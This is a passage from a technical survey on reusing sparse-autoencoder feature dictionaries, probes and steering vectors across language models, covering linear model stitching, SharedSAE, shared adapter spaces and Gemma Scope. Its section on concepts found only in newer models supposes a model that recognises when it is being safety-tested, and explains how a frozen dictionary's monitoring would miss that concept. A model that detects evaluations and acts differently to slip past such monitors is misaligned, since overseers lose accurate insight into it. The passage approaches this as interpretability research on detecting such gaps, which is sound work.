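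### Early evidence from matched features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each of two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They ran the same text through both models and correlated each feature's activations with those of every feature in the other dictionary, which requires no map between the models. The median feature's best match had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. The dictionaries also had different seeds, so some of the poor matches may come from the SAEs rather than the models, as Paulo and Belrose's seed experiments would suggest.

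Features that fire together can seem to have different effects. Two Arabic features had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Most of those tokens were implausible, and the small effects on them looked like noise. Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's effect on the token that actually came next. Correlations of this measure, which they call attribution, agreed closely with activation correlations.

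Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to larger models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or padding, shared no keyword among their top tokens, or reused a feature from another pair. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, but only 7% did when they compared Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B.

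They scored the surviving pairs in two ways. SVCCA measures how well a linear map can line up the two sets of decoder vectors, with 1 as a perfect score. The other score is a measure of whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, but the distance score was only 0.195. A pure rotation would preserve distances, so these figures suggest that the map between the two models also has to stretch the space.

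Groups of features on one subject also lined up better than shuffled pairs from the same group. The shuffled score is in brackets:

| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
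| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

Only the Gemma country group failed the significance test. But the scores cover just the roughly one-fifth of features that survived the filters, and Lan and colleagues paired those features using at most 30,000 tokens of text. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would probably not have fired in that sample.

### Fitting the maps and deriving the new dictionary

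A linear map can carry the dictionary itself, as Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, showed. They worked with pairs of models from the same family, a smaller model A and a larger model B. For a chosen layer of A, they picked the layer of B whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with it. They then fitted two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), one up from A to B and one back down:

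$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = M_\uparrow h_A + u_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = M_\downarrow h_B + u_\downarrow$$

Both maps learn from the activations of the two models on the same web text. The loss adds four squared errors:

$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\|^2$$

The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two push the maps toward being inverses of each other, and Chen and colleagues give them the same weight as the first two ($\alpha = 1$).

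To use A's dictionary on B, they map B's activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. In the notation used earlier, with encoder $E$, decoder $D$ and constants $b$ and $c$, the down-mapped activation produces the code

$$z = \sigma\big(E(M_\downarrow h_B + u_\downarrow - c) + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the SAE's activation function, such as TopK. Mapping the reconstruction back up gives

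$$\hat{h}_B = M_\uparrow(Dz + c) + u_\uparrow$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary SAE that works directly on B:

$$E' = EM_\downarrow, \quad b' = b + E(u_\downarrow - c), \quad D' = M_\uparrow D, \quad c' = M_\uparrow c + u_\uparrow$$

so that $z = \sigma(E'h_B + b')$ and $\hat{h}_B = D'z + c'$. The new dictionary has the same number of features in the same order, so feature 512 in B starts out as a translation of feature 512 in A. The team doesn't have to match anything, and it can try the old labels straight away.

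A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose both models have two-dimensional activations, and B's space is A's space turned by 90 degrees, doubled in size and shifted by one unit:

$$T_\uparrow(x, y) = (1 - 2y,\; 2x), \qquad T_\downarrow(x, y) = (0.5y,\; 0.5 - 0.5x)$$

Model A's dictionary has a feature for month names whose encoder row and decoder vector are both (0.6, 0.8), with no bias terms. On the word "March", A's activation is (3, 4), so the feature fires at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. Model B's activation on the same word is (−7, 6). Applying A's encoder row to this activation gives 0.6 × (−7) + 0.8 × 6 = 0.6, so the feature barely fires.

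The formulas turn the encoder row into (−0.4, 0.3) with a constant of 0.4, and the decoder vector into (−1.6, 1.2) with a constant of (1, 0). The feature now fires at 2.8 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 5, as it did in A. The reconstruction is 5 × (−1.6, 1.2) + (1, 0) = (−7, 6), which is correct.

If B had a third dimension with no counterpart in A, the down map would discard it, and no transferred feature could detect or rebuild anything there. This happens in practice because B is wider than A. Pythia 70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia 160M has 768, so the transferred features miss a third of the larger space until the dictionary gets further training.

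### How well the transferred dictionaries fit

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs without any further training. The loss columns show how far the next-token loss rises:

| Pair | Explained variance in A | Explained variance in B | Loss rise in A | Loss rise in B | Loss rise in B from the maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 83% | 48% | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 89% | 61% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
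| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 79% | 58% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The last column shows the result of mapping B's activations down to A and back up without an SAE. The transferred dictionaries explained 21 to 35 percentage points less variance than the originals in their own models, a much larger drop than when Mistral's base dictionary was used on its chat version. A loss increase of 2.16 would make the reconstruction in Pythia 160M useless for most purposes.

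Chen and colleagues suggest the missing dimensions as a partial explanation. But the round trip through A has the same bottleneck and raised the loss by only 0.04 on GPT-2, so most of the 0.96 must come from how the dictionary and the maps interact. The down-mapped activations may differ slightly from those the dictionary was trained on, causing the wrong features to activate. On Gemma, the rise of 0.85 is close to the sum of the dictionary's own error and the maps' error.

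### Using the transferred dictionary as a starting point

The transferred dictionary works better as the starting point for a new training run. On Pythia 160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than a random start. That figure includes the computation for fitting the maps, which is about 1% of what a full SAE run uses. The advantage held across several dictionary sizes, but for small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than the transfer saved. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with similar results.

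The saving applies only if the team already has a dictionary for the smaller model. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, training that dictionary takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and training one for the larger model from scratch takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Even with a 50% saving on the larger run, doing both takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, so it makes no sense to train the small dictionary only as a starting point. The estimates exclude the computation used to run the language models and collect activations.

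The advantage may shrink at larger scale. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which reconstruction error falls with computation to the power of 0.16 from a random start and 0.14 from a transferred one. On GPT-2, the exponents are 0.15 and 0.10. They describe these fits as rough, so the fits don't establish at what budget the advantage would disappear.

During further training, the transferred decoder vectors moved less from their starting positions than randomly initialized ones did. This suggests that the old labels may still apply, but Chen and colleagues didn't score any labels on the larger model, so we don't know what share would still be accurate. The new dictionary also inherits dead features from the old one. A loss term that revives dead features might fix this, but Chen and colleagues left it out to simplify their compute estimates.

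### Probes and steering vectors

A team that doesn't need the whole dictionary can move single directions. A probe (a simple classifier on activations) and a steering vector must be mapped differently, even when they start as the same direction. Suppose the map from A to B doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the direction in A is (1, 1). Adding the steering vector (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. A probe with the same direction computes $x + y$ in A, so it has to halve B's first coordinate to get the same score, which makes its direction in B (0.5, 1). The cosine similarity between (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) is only 0.8.

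*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general rule that a steering vector moves through the forward map and a probe moves through the transpose of the reverse map. The two methods coincide only if the map is a rotation. A transferred dictionary already follows this rule, since its decoder uses the forward (up) map and its encoder uses the reverse (down) map.

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and tested them on eight text classification datasets. Without retraining, probes built on a few SAE features did better than random features on most datasets, but did poorly on code and language identification. After retraining on the same transferred features, they nearly matched probes built on the larger model's own SAE. Probes on the full activation also transferred well, which suggests that a team could keep some monitoring tools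 without transferring a dictionary.

For steering, they computed vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The share of answers in the target language was:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
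| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 20 languages | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The 9B model's own vectors were poor for several languages, including French, so its averages make the transfer look better than it was. The results for the 2B model are easier to interpret. German and Spanish vectors worked almost as well after the transfer, while Hungarian and Latvian ones stopped working.

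Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, which they also used to fit the maps. In a separate test on the instruction-tuned Gemma models, vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. They think this is because they computed those vectors at the end of the chat template, whose special tokens were not in the text used to fit the maps. A team working with chat models should therefore include chat logs when it fits the map.

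### Which features move well

To compare kinds of feature, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it fired on the original and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural, while one for food is semantic. The sorting is noisy, since a feature for the word "But" counts as structural.

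Chen and colleagues then computed Bricken and colleagues' attribution score for each feature in A and for its translation in B, and correlated the two. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features either transferred very well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts, while the directions that handle grammar stay similar.

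Frequency may explain much of this difference, as they acknowledge. Structural features fire more often, and a map trained on squared error reduces its error most by getting frequent directions right. Suppose one feature fires with strength 10 on 5% of tokens and another fires with the same strength on one token in 100,000. Losing the first adds 5 to the average squared error, while losing the second adds only 0.001, which barely changes the map's overall score. A team that moves a safety library should therefore test its rare features individually, on text chosen to activate them.

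Some features kept their specific function after translation. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), and its translation switched off a head in GPT-2 medium. However, the translated feature also switched on a different head there, so a feature can keep its function and still have new effects.

### Unrelated and larger models

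All three pairs come from a single family with a shared tokenizer, and Lan and colleagues also compared only models with the same tokenizer. A later paper, *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), fits affine maps between instruction-tuned models of 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't require a shared tokenizer because it pairs tokens by their character positions in the text.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps between every pair of five models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. After an activation was mapped into another model, the nearest of 32 candidates there came from the same text 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But picking one text out of 32 is much easier than placing thousands of feature directions accurately, and each map had up to four million parameters fitted to only 128 examples.

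The type of map also matters. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) moved steering vectors between models with a rotation, and they scored 5.6 points lower on its measure of steering success than vectors computed in the target model. Ordinary linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. This may be because regression can shrink a rare direction almost to nothing, while a rotation into a space of at least the same size keeps its length. Chen and colleagues used unrestricted maps, so a team might get better results for rare features by trying both unrestricted maps and rotations.

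Maps can also help label features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder vector, and uses small adapters to move vectors from 1B and 4B models into a 27B model's space. The 27B model described the 1B model's features better than the 1B model did on all three test sets.

The largest model to which Chen and colleagues transferred a dictionary has 9 billion parameters. They also transferred dictionaries only from smaller to larger models, and a transferred dictionary can't contain features for concepts that the smaller model never learned. Researchers would have to find those features through further training on the larger model, then label them. Each new model also needs its own maps and round of training. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several models to try to avoid this.

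## SharedSAE: one frozen dictionary that later models are fitted to

The linear maps in the previous section reuse a dictionary trained for a single model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues instead train one dictionary on several models at once, freeze it, and fit each new model to it. Feature 512, for example, should then mean the same thing in every model, so one label could serve them all.

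A crosscoder also has one list of features and a decoder for each model, but its encoder needs the activations of all its models. In SharedSAE, each model has its own encoder, so it can use the dictionary without the other models' activations.

Ognev and colleagues began with four base models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with 128 active per token, and covers the residual stream about 85% of the way through each model.

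### Lining up the text

The four models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another. Their activations are comparable only at points where they have processed the same text, so Ognev and colleagues wrote a program that steps through the four token sequences together. If the next token decodes to the same text in all four, the program records that position. If not, it keeps adding a token to whichever sequence has the shortest text until all four match. It saves each model's activation at the last token of the matched stretch.

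In 93% of cases, single tokens matched immediately. The program stops trying to match a stretch once it passes 16 tokens, which happened in only 9 of about 11,500 chunks of text. These failures involved long strings of digits and scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some tokenizers split into smaller pieces. The process produced 4 million aligned positions from English educational web pages, 3.9 million of them for training.

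### Choosing the active features

Each model's encoder scores every feature in the shared list. For model $m$ with activation $x_m$, the scores are

$$a_m = \text{ReLU}\left(E_m(x_m - c_m) + b_m\right)$$

One set of 128 features, $I$, then applies to all the models at that position. The selection rule is

$$I = \begin{cases} \text{TopK}\left(\sum_{m} \dfrac{a_m}{\|a_m\| + \epsilon}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-p \\[2ex] \text{TopK}(a_u) & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

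where $u$ is one model picked at random, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $p$ is 0.5 in training. In the first case all the models vote. In the second, one model chooses for everyone.

Dividing each model's scores by their length keeps one model from dominating the vote. Suppose Llama's scores for four features are (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), Gemma's are (0, 0, 600, 800), and the rule keeps two features. Adding the raw scores would select features 3 and 4, which only Gemma scores above zero. After the division, the sum is (0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8), so the rule selects features 1 and 4, each model's highest-scoring feature. Typical activation sizes in the four real models differ by a factor of around a thousand. When Ognev and colleagues left out the division, Gemma had 93% of the vote.

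Each model keeps its own scores for the selected features and rebuilds its activation with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}_m = D_m(a_m \odot \mathbf{1}_I) + c_m$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_I$ stands for a vector that is 1 for the selected features and 0 elsewhere, so the product sets the other scores to zero. Each model's scores must also rebuild every other model's activation, after a rescaling that allows for the difference in size:

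$$\hat{x}_{m \to m'} = D_{m'}\left(s_{m \to m'}\, a_m \odot \mathbf{1}_I\right) + c_{m'}$$

Here $s_{m \to m'}$ is the length of the second model's encoder output divided by the length of the first's, both taken before the ReLU. The loss adds the two kinds of error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{\|x_m - \hat{x}_m\|^2}{\|x_m\|^2} + \frac{\lambda}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \ne m'} \frac{\|x_{m'} - \hat{x}_{m \to m'}\|^2}{\|x_{m'}\|^2} + \frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

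$N$ is the number of models, $\lambda$ is 1, and the last term revives dead features. The second sum ties each feature number to one meaning. Without it, one model could use feature 512 for weekdays while another used it for percent signs. In an early version of the experiment, setting $\lambda$ to 0 cut the variance that one model's scores explained in another from 0.602 to 0.042, but each model still rebuilt its own activations about as well.

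Letting one model choose alone half the time prepares the encoders for ordinary use, when a team would run only one model. In the same early version, this step raised Gemma's score when it chose alone from 0.155 to 0.727.

### Fit and agreement across the four models

For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a dedicated dictionary of the same size and sparsity for each model. They trained all the dictionaries until the fit stopped improving, then tested them on held-out text, with features selected separately for each model. The last two columns give the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation (lower is better).

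| Model | Explained variance, dedicated | Explained variance, shared | KL, dedicated | KL, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 | 0.804 | 0.186 | 0.309 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 | 0.794 | 0.399 | 0.438 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.262 | 0.279 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.246 | 0.293 |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.330 |

Sharing one dictionary lowers explained variance by about three percentage points. It affects predictions more, raising KL divergence by a fifth on average and by two-thirds for Qwen3. Loss recovered barely differs (0.957 for the shared dictionary and 0.963 for the dedicated ones), even though Ognev and colleagues used the mean activation as the baseline, a stricter test than zeroing.

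The case for sharing rests on how strongly each feature's activations correlate across models. Ognev and colleagues measured this for every pair of models on the same text, with each model's active features selected independently, and the median correlation was 0.785. When they instead paired each feature in one model's dedicated dictionary with its most correlated counterpart in another's, the median was 0.43. Two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 with different seeds reached 0.77 by this method, though that figure comes from a single pair. So features in the shared dictionary correlated across four different models about as well as matched features did across two dictionaries for the same model.

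The comparison favours SharedSAE, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, because its loss includes a term that rewards agreement and the dedicated dictionaries were trained without one. They repeated the test on Wikipedia, which they had not used for training, and the median was 0.72, so the agreement isn't limited to the training text. The agreement is also incomplete, since only about 59 of the 128 features selected for a token in each model are shared by all four models.

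### Fitting a new model to the frozen dictionary

To add a model, a team first runs it on the stored text and finds its tokens that end at the recorded positions. The team then trains a new encoder, decoder and set of bias terms for the model, leaving the original models' encoders and decoders unchanged. In half of the training steps, the original models jointly determine which features are active, and those features are used to reconstruct the new model's activations. In the other half, the new model's own encoder determines which features are active.

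The frozen part is therefore the numbered list of features and the original models' record of when each one fires. The method keeps the feature labels but learns new decoder vectors from scratch for the new model, which is the reverse of what a linear map does.

Ognev and colleagues first tested this by leaving out one of the four models, training a dictionary on the other three, and then fitting the fourth. With the new model choosing alone, they report that the fits reached 97% to 98% of those of dedicated dictionaries. These percentages match a set of dedicated dictionaries with lower scores than the ones in the table above, probably because those dictionaries had trained for only eight passes over the data, as the adapted models did. Dividing by the fully trained scores gives lower figures:

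| Model left out | Explained variance after fitting | Share of the lower dedicated score | Share of the fully trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.793 | 97% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.769 | 98% | 95% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.776 | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.812 | 98% | 94% |

They then fitted three further models to the dictionary trained on all four:

- Qwen3.5-2B is a hybrid in which three of every four layers use linear attention, a cheaper mechanism that none of the original models has. It reached 0.97 of the explained variance of its own dedicated dictionary.
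- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chat version of one of the original models, reached 1.006.
- Hunyuan-1.8B, from Tencent, reached 1.010.

A ratio above 1 means that the model did slightly better with the frozen dictionary than with its own dedicated one. If the dedicated dictionaries were also trained for only eight passes, training them longer would probably bring the ratios below 1.

The steps in which the new model selects features alone are essential. Without them, Qwen3.5-2B still matched a jointly trained dictionary when the original models selected its features, but when it selected them alone, its explained variance fell from 0.779 to 0.349.

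Fitting a full encoder and decoder also worked much better than using linear maps. Ognev and colleagues fitted linear maps between the new model's activations and Qwen3's, then used Qwen3's part of the shared dictionary. The maps reached 69% of the dedicated fit for Gemma and 67% for Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 98% and 97% for the fitted encoders and decoders. But Gemma's encoder and decoder have about 75 million parameters to train, compared with about 5 million for its maps.

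Each added model has as many parameters to train as a dedicated dictionary of the same size. Fitting one of the four models took 45 to 49 minutes on a single GPU, so compute isn't an obstacle at this scale, but the method doesn't save any. It doesn't save much on labelling either, since new labels for 32,768 features would cost about $7 at the price Paulo and colleagues give. The saving comes from reusing hand-checked features and monitoring tools, which depend on each feature keeping the same number. In return, a team has to keep the aligned text and either the original models or their stored activations.

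The Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct result is weaker evidence about chat models than it looks. Ognev and colleagues measured the fit on educational web pages, while a chat model behaves distinctively in conversations. They conclude from the ratio of 1.006 that the base models' labels carry over to the chat version without loss of reconstruction, but a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a label is still right, as the refusal features that changed role in Gemma 2 2B showed.

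More direct evidence comes from six features that Ognev and colleagues had found by searching for particular concepts. They checked whether these features fired on the same text in the three added models as in the original four. For a feature about hypothetical statements, such as those with "would", the correlations were between 0.95 and 0.99. For a feature about programming, they were as low as 0.64. Educational web pages contain little code, so the programming feature's strongest activations came from only eight or nine passages, and the added models had few examples to learn it from.

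### Whether one label works for every model

Ognev and colleagues tested labels on 100 features, including common and rare ones, with a method called FADE that gives four scores:

- Clarity measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous.
- Responsiveness measures whether the feature fires on text that fits the label.
- Purity measures whether it stays silent on other text.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way the label suggests.

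They wrote one label per feature from the excerpts on which the models jointly activated it most, then scored that label separately in each model. Only 10.6% of these label-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9, the level they required before reading the other scores. The table compares those pairs with labels for the dedicated dictionaries that passed the same test:

| | Shared dictionary | Dedicated dictionaries (lowest to highest) |
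|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed | 10.6% | 4.1% to 10.2% |
| Responsiveness | 0.642 | 0.558 to 0.625 |
| Purity | 0.463 | 0.373 to 0.451 |
| Faithfulness | 0.281 | 0.320 to 0.414 |

The labelling procedure produces few clear labels for any of these dictionaries, so sharing does not explain why so few pass. But there is little value in preserving a library in which nine of ten labels fail the test, however it was trained. The scores are also rough, because 10.6% of 400 pairs is only about 42. The shared dictionary had lower faithfulness than every dedicated one. None of the differences was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

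To test transfer, Ognev and colleagues took the roughly 17% of labels that passed in at least one model and scored them in all four. Average clarity was 0.850. That average includes the model in which the label passed, so the average for the other three must be between 0.80 and 0.83. Most labels that are clear in one model therefore remain fairly clear in the others, though their average clarity there is below the passing threshold.

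A second test gave a more favourable result. Ognev and colleagues labelled each of 90 features four times, once from each model's own excerpts, and compared the labels only afterwards. All four labels described the same concept for 88 of the 90 features. The team had chosen features that several models used and whose activations agreed closely, so this result is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

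What a feature does varies more between models than when it fires. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on how well it reflects the input and how well it influences the output. The correlations between models' scores averaged 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. They also added each of 280 features to the activations and listed the 30 tokens that became most likely. For a typical feature, the lists from two models overlapped by 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. The true similarity is probably higher, since the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen3, which counted as different tokens.

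In a steering test on 12 features, the target concept became more common in the text of all four models, while adding random features of the same strength had almost no effect. Steering worked for broad topics such as geology, but never for features that detect a particular kind of token, such as month names. A team could reasonably use a shared label to read a new model's activations, but it should retest the intervention on that model before using the feature to change the model's behaviour.

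### Concepts that only the newer model has

Suppose a developer adds a model that has learned to recognise when it is being tested for safety, a concept the original 1-billion-parameter base models lack. The frozen dictionary has no feature for this concept because it records what the original models had in common.

The training method makes the dictionary likely to miss concepts found in only one model. In half of the training steps, features are selected jointly across the models, and in every step a feature lowers the loss more if it helps reconstruct several models' activations. Of the 32,768 features, Ognev and colleagues found 24 that respond in only one of the four original models, 21 of them in Gemma. The dictionary probably left out other concepts specific to some of the models.

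A concept can also be missing from the dictionary because it is rare in the training text. According to a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a sparse dictionary approximately recovers the most prevalent concepts, and a larger dictionary adds less prevalent ones. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would occur about 39 times in the 3.9 million positions that Ognev and colleagues used, and it would compete with far more common concepts for one of the dictionary's 32,768 places.

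The direction of a concept missing from the dictionary may end up in the reconstruction error or spread over existing features whose labels don't fit it, as with a base model's dictionary run on a chat model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, notes that changing an SAE's features cannot affect the reconstruction error, which limits what an analysis of features can establish.

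Training a new encoder and decoder could also assign the new model's new concept to a feature that the original models rarely activate. This would be worse for a library, because the fit would look good even though the feature's old label was false. The steps in which the original models select the features discourage such reuse, but they have little effect on a feature that those models almost never select.

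Average reconstruction scores would not reveal any of this, since they give little weight to rare tokens, as Ognev and colleagues note. Their dictionaries trained with different seeds differed by up to 0.003 in explained variance. Even losing a concept that makes up half the variance of the activations in which it appears would lower explained variance by that much only if the concept appeared on at least about one token in 170.

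A team can find features that have changed meaning by comparing each feature's activations in the old and new models, as with fine-tuned models. To find concepts missing from the dictionary, it can read the excerpts where the new model's reconstruction error most exceeds the original models' errors at the same positions. Both checks need text in which the new behaviour appears. For a concept such as being tested, the team would need transcripts of evaluations rather than web pages.

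### A separate place for each model's own features

One remedy is to give each model some features of its own alongside the shared ones. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, do this for image models. They first project every model's activations into a space of the same size, where a single encoder produces the sparse code. A learned gate, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then divides the code into a shared part and a private part:

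$$z^{\text{shared}} = z \odot g, \qquad z^{\text{private}} = z \odot (1 - g)$$

All the models share one decoder, and each model also has a private decoder. The reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. A loss term trains the shared decoder to reconstruct the activation on its own, so that the private decoders don't dominate the reconstruction. Unlike SharedSAE, this design gives every model the same decoder vectors for the shared features, as well as the same feature numbers.

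On the three models used in training, the shared part explained about 54% of the variance, and the two parts together explained 60%. Single-model SAEs explained 71%, so sharing reduced the explained variance more than it did in SharedSAE.

Zhu and Luo then added CLIP, a model that links images with text, which they had not used in training. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared decoder, and trained a new input projection and a private decoder for CLIP. Training converged within four or five passes over the data. The shared part of the reconstruction explained 48% or 50% of the variance, depending on the weight of the shared-only loss term, and the whole reconstruction explained 83%.

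A third of CLIP's variance therefore depended on new private directions that have no existing labels. The 83% may also overstate the fit. The original models scored 60%, but their input projections were random and fixed, while CLIP's was trainable. If Zhu and Luo measured the fit after the projection, training could have raised the score by making the projected activations easier to rebuild. They did not test whether the shared features kept their meanings in CLIP, and they leave open whether the method works for language models.

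### Adapters to a shared dense space

The number of parameters SharedSAE needs for each new model grows with dictionary size. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 16 million features, the size Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, a new encoder and decoder would together have about 130 billion parameters. Fitting the dictionary to a new model would then be as much work as training a new dictionary.

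Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid this by having models share a dense space of 3,072 dimensions and training the SAE inside it. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small networks. They trained the space on four models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, then froze it. Adding a new model requires training only its two adapters, on text paired with the original models' average position in the space. For OLMo-2-7B, the adapters have about 25 million parameters regardless of dictionary size, and about 10,000 positions of text were enough to align the model.

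Kim and colleagues trained one TopK SAE, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token, on the four original models. On matching text, the number of features active in both models of a pair was about 0.6 of the number active in either. This overlap was the same for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. They show one feature for numbers and one for nationalities as examples of features that keep their meaning, both chosen from among the features that agreed most. They did not score any labels.

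The cost in accuracy was higher than for SharedSAE. Splicing in the shared reconstruction raised the next-token loss by between 2.3 and 5.7 times as much as a dictionary trained on the model's own activations did:

| Model | Loss rise, shared SAE | Loss rise, own SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.189 | 0.082 |
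| OLMo-2-7B (added later) | 0.398 | 0.128 |

Kim and colleagues express these results as 94% to 99% of the usefulness of each model's own SAE, but they use a zeroed activation as the baseline, which inflates the figures.

OLMo is also a clear example of how a good reconstruction score can hide lost information. Inside the shared space, the SAE left 10.6% of OLMo's variance unexplained, less than for any of the original models, yet OLMo had the largest rise in next-token loss. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the adapter into the 3,072-dimensional space has to discard some of them before the SAE is applied. Mapping OLMo's activations into the space and back without the SAE kept only 73% of their variance, compared with about 98% for the original models. A team should therefore measure the fit in the new model's own activation space.

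Simpler tools transferred better than the SAE. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine subjects, such as refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, on the original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC was 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the original models. The bias probe fell the most, from at least 0.956 to 0.853. They also reused a tool, built by other researchers for Qwen2.5-7B, that describes activations in plain English. A classifier used these descriptions to identify which of the nine subjects a text was about, and was correct for 95% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations and 85% of those for OLMo. Almost all of the extra errors for OLMo were on sentiment, where the classifier identified only 6% of the texts.

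Kim and colleagues excluded five of their nine candidate models. Before training, they fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and measured how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. A failed linear map may not rule out shared features, because Ognev and colleagues fitted Gemma-3-1B to a shared dictionary, though that model is smaller than Gemma-3-4B and they used a later layer.

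Larger models may fit the shared space less well. Kim and colleagues added ten more models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. Mapping a model into the space and back preserved 97% of the variance for Falcon3-10B, but only 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 59% for Qwen3-14B, the largest. A developer that expects its models to become wider would need to choose a large enough space at the start, because widening the space later would change the coordinates that every existing probe and feature depends on.

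## Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope: what published libraries cost and whether they will serve frontier models

SharedSAE is a research prototype on models with one or two billion parameters. The developers who publish large libraries have so far trained new dictionaries for each model generation. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen team did it for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

### Three published libraries

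| Library | Models | Places covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, three places in each | 16,000 to 1 million |
| | Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream at three layers | 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Every layer, three places in each | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Three Qwen3 and four Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

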